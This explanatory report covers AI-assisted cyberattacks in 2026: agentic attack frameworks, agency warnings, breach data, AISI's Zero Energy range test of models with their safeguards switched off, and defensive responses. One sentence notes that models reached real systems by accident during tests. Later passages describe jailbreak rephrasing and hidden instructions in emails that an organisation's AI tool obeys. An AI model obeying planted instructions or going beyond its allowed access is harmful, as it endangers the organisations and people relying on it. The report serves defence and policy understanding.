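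In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance wanted the whole of society to respond (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*).

Software makers responded with record numbers of patches over the summer. But in late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Britain's NCSC took a similar view when it published its annual review on 3 November, although its officials cited the growing number of discovered flaws as evidence that AI had begun to change cyber security. The agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented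 rise in incidents within months. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can both be true. If attackers use AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, AI-assisted attacks rise faster than attacks as a whole. Victims may also take weeks to discover a break-in and report it. The annual review, which includes the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), covers the year to 31 August, so most of its evidence comes from before the rise.

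### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers combined public agentic frameworks, mainly Artex, with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About nine in ten first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, though some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

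On 21 October Microsoft attributed the attack on ConnectWise's customers to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose AI agents sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. CrowdStrike, a security company, linked Artex to another China-based group, Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations in October, including foreign ministries on several continents. It planted malware at nine of them, fewer than one in twenty, but a low success rate matters less to an attacker when each additional attempt takes little effort.

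At the end of November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) disclosed that the agency had handled "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. On 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other sectors worldwide. Its notice calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the term, so it doesn't mean that the attackers had a new kind of AI.

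In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, as they had in 2025. The larger change was that more people could carry out such attacks. The 2025 group had built its own framework and depended on a company that could close its accounts. A year later, an attacker could download a framework and run it with an open-weight model.

Most of these attackers used familiar weaknesses. The NCSC said an organisation might once have left a forgotten key or an unprotected interface exposed for years without trouble, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. It added that basic security measures would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Models also reached real systems by accident during security tests in the summer, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

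*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) describes a possible exception. It cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers had apparently used another framework, Cairn, to find a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. One possible case does not contradict the NCSC's general finding, but it is a reason not to assume that attackers will exploit only known flaws.

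The frameworks are also noisy, as the heavy traffic from Artex showed. Attackers who use them "trade stealth for speed", as Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. The noise helps only organisations that monitor their alerts. If attackers start on the hospital at 2 am and need three hours to gain privileged access, they may have had that access for three hours by the time someone reads the alarm at 8.

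### Which changes can be traced to AI

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. However, a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of reports can exceed the number of break-ins.

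Firms that help victims after a break-in also told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to Greig. The CIA, the FBI and the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture all disclosed breaches within a few weeks. These disclosures coincided with the warnings about AI, but CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with AI frameworks. There were also several outages in November, but officials blamed most of them on technical faults, according to Skinner.

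| Change | Link to AI |
|---|---|
| The ConnectWise and Vapor Panda campaigns | Direct: investigators identified the framework |
| Incidents that CISA handled | Direct, but CISA gives no count and does not separate attempts from break-ins |
| Record numbers of patches | Direct where a vendor credits AI, as Microsoft does |
| Japan's breach reports | Partial: AI probably explains some of the rise, but nobody has published how much |
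| More work for response firms | Partial: the timing fits, but the figures include attacks of every kind |
| Breaches at US departments | Mostly coincidence in time, unless investigators publish a link |
| Most of the November outages | None: officials found technical faults |

The best evidence that an attacker used a particular framework is a trace specific to it, such as its name in a file or in the requests it sends. Rapid bursts of requests are weaker evidence because ordinary scanning software also sends them.

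Even clear evidence that an attacker used AI doesn't show that AI caused the attack. A group that already wanted to rob a bank might have tried without AI, only more slowly. CISA says the frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each one. The best measure of AI's effect is therefore the number of attacks that would not have happened without it, but no agency has published an estimate.

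### A steady share of a growing number

Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which people who doubt that AI has changed much can cite as evidence.

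A steady share of a larger total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4 per cent, attackers exploit 700 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 out of 100,000. If they could exploit only 700 however many became public, the share would have fallen to 0.7 per cent of the larger total. The share didn't fall, which suggests that attackers kept pace with the growth in discovery.

About 69 of every 70 recorded flaws have no known exploitation, so if defenders could tell which flaws attackers would choose, they could leave most of the others until later. But they have to make that judgement for twice as many flaws, and some of the newest have not been public long enough for attacks to appear.

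A count of exploited flaws does not measure harm. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, and a break-in with a stolen password may not involve a flaw. Attackers may also exploit a smaller share of the flaws that AI finds than of other flaws. They exploited about 0.5 per cent of the CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December the British government published evidence that the best models could do much more than exploit forgotten passwords. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new cyber range, Zero Energy, that is much harder to break into than The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps to represent a fictional firm with valuable commercial research, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices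 and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted route for the model to find.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
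| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. All three models came out between July and November, so OpenAI's models went from never solving the range to always solving it within about four months. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

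Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest that the model's true success rate on this network is at least about 74 per cent, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Zero Energy was easier than a real target in several ways. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords.

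Nobody was defending the network, either. AISI did not test whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access after defenders respond or do lasting damage. An attack that takes 15 hours gives a watchful security team time to intervene, but a hospital with one IT employee might not notice it until the next day. Because the safeguards were off, the results also don't show what a member of the public could do with the model. They are more relevant to someone who steals the model, gets past its safeguards or later obtains an equally capable open-weight one.

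The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard. But it cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It also said that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

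Its advice starts with the systems outsiders can reach. Organisations should disconnect whatever does not need the internet, put much of the rest behind a login system or private network, and patch the remaining exposed systems within hours. If they cannot patch, scan or monitor an old internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it and meanwhile assume attackers may already be inside. For the hospital, this means taking the unsupported scanner off the internet now.

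### What defenders have changed

Reducing exposure works even against flaws nobody has found yet. An AI agent cannot attack the image library from the internet if it cannot reach any device that uses the library. CISA also advises reducing exposure, and suggests dividing networks into separate parts so that an intruder in one cannot easily enter another. It also wants organisations to replace passwords with login methods that attackers cannot defeat with fraudulent emails.

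Faster patching is harder. Software makers are releasing more patches, but Moody's reported a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws, while the NCSC's target is hours. CISA therefore tells system owners to start with the highest-risk flaws. The FBI warns about relying on severity ratings, because AI agents quickly combine several minor weaknesses to gain full control. Organisations should therefore first remove the weaknesses that could give attackers access to important systems. For example, an old test account with a weak password may look trivial, but removing it is urgent if it leads to patient records.

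Governments are also using AI to look for such weaknesses. The British government planned a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS, then extended it to working government systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. The NCSC is now setting up a £70 million centre to search for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar but smaller exercise that AISI's engineers ran on their own computers.

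AI companies can act against attackers who use their services. OpenAI monitors accounts it considers higher risk more closely and refuses a wider range of their cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreak attempts seeking prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can rephrase a refused request, so the refusal rate does not measure how many of them would give up. When attackers use illegal resellers, the company may know the reseller's account but not who is behind the attack.

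Defenders now share much more of what they learn than Anthropic did in 2025. CISA's alert directs readers to reports from the FBI, Canada's cyber agency, the NCSC, Google and Microsoft. The FBI has published network addresses and other traces of recent attacks, the kind of evidence that critics said Anthropic's account lacked. An address may later belong to an innocent user, so the FBI asks organisations to check each one before blocking it. The FBI has also started Countershift, a programme that *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes as a six-step approach to preparing for attacks, responding faster and reporting them.

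### Whether defenders can automate as freely as attackers

A defence that waits for a person to act may come too late to stop an attack that takes less than three hours. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and have staff review these actions afterwards. CISA is more cautious and asks organisations to name people who can take steps that the organisation has tested and approved in advance.

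In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can." An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of whether an exploit worked, and can try again with little to lose if it didn't. A defender's agent often cannot tell whether it has prevented an attack, and it acts on systems that people are using. If it blocks the wrong connection, a hospital may lose access to its records just as it would in an attack.

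Chismon therefore expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. Events in the autumn fit that forecast, because attackers adopted Artex within weeks of its release, while Britain was still planning its own network of defensive agents. This comparison is a little unfair to defenders, who had by then used AI to find and repair thousands of flaws. But Chismon's argument is mainly about stopping intruders, which is a different job from finding flaws.

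The NCSC's annual review is more hopeful about the longer term, and says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders." Defenders own the systems under attack, so they can add sensors, change the network and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an attacker has to work out what is there. Zero Energy did not test this advantage, because nobody used it to defend the simulated firm. The review adds that defenders will benefit only if they invest and adopt AI carefully, which the hospital has so far been unable to do.

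The two views conflict less if defensive actions are sorted by the harm a mistake would do. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and whether staff can reverse it. An agent that mistakenly locks one employee's account for ten minutes causes a small inconvenience, but one that disconnects an intensive care unit could kill patients. Organisations can automate the first kind of action now and keep a person in charge of the second, though fast-moving attackers will still benefit from the delay that human review adds.

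Defensive agents can also give attackers a new way in. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in an email or invoice that an organisation's AI tool will read and obey. It advises organisations to design any tool that reads outside material so that it needs a person's approval to make payments, alter records or change settings. Requiring approval reduces the danger but brings back some of the delay that automation was meant to remove.

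Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, in which the NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. The agents will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon considers the safety of fully autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and tells organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" while researchers work on it.
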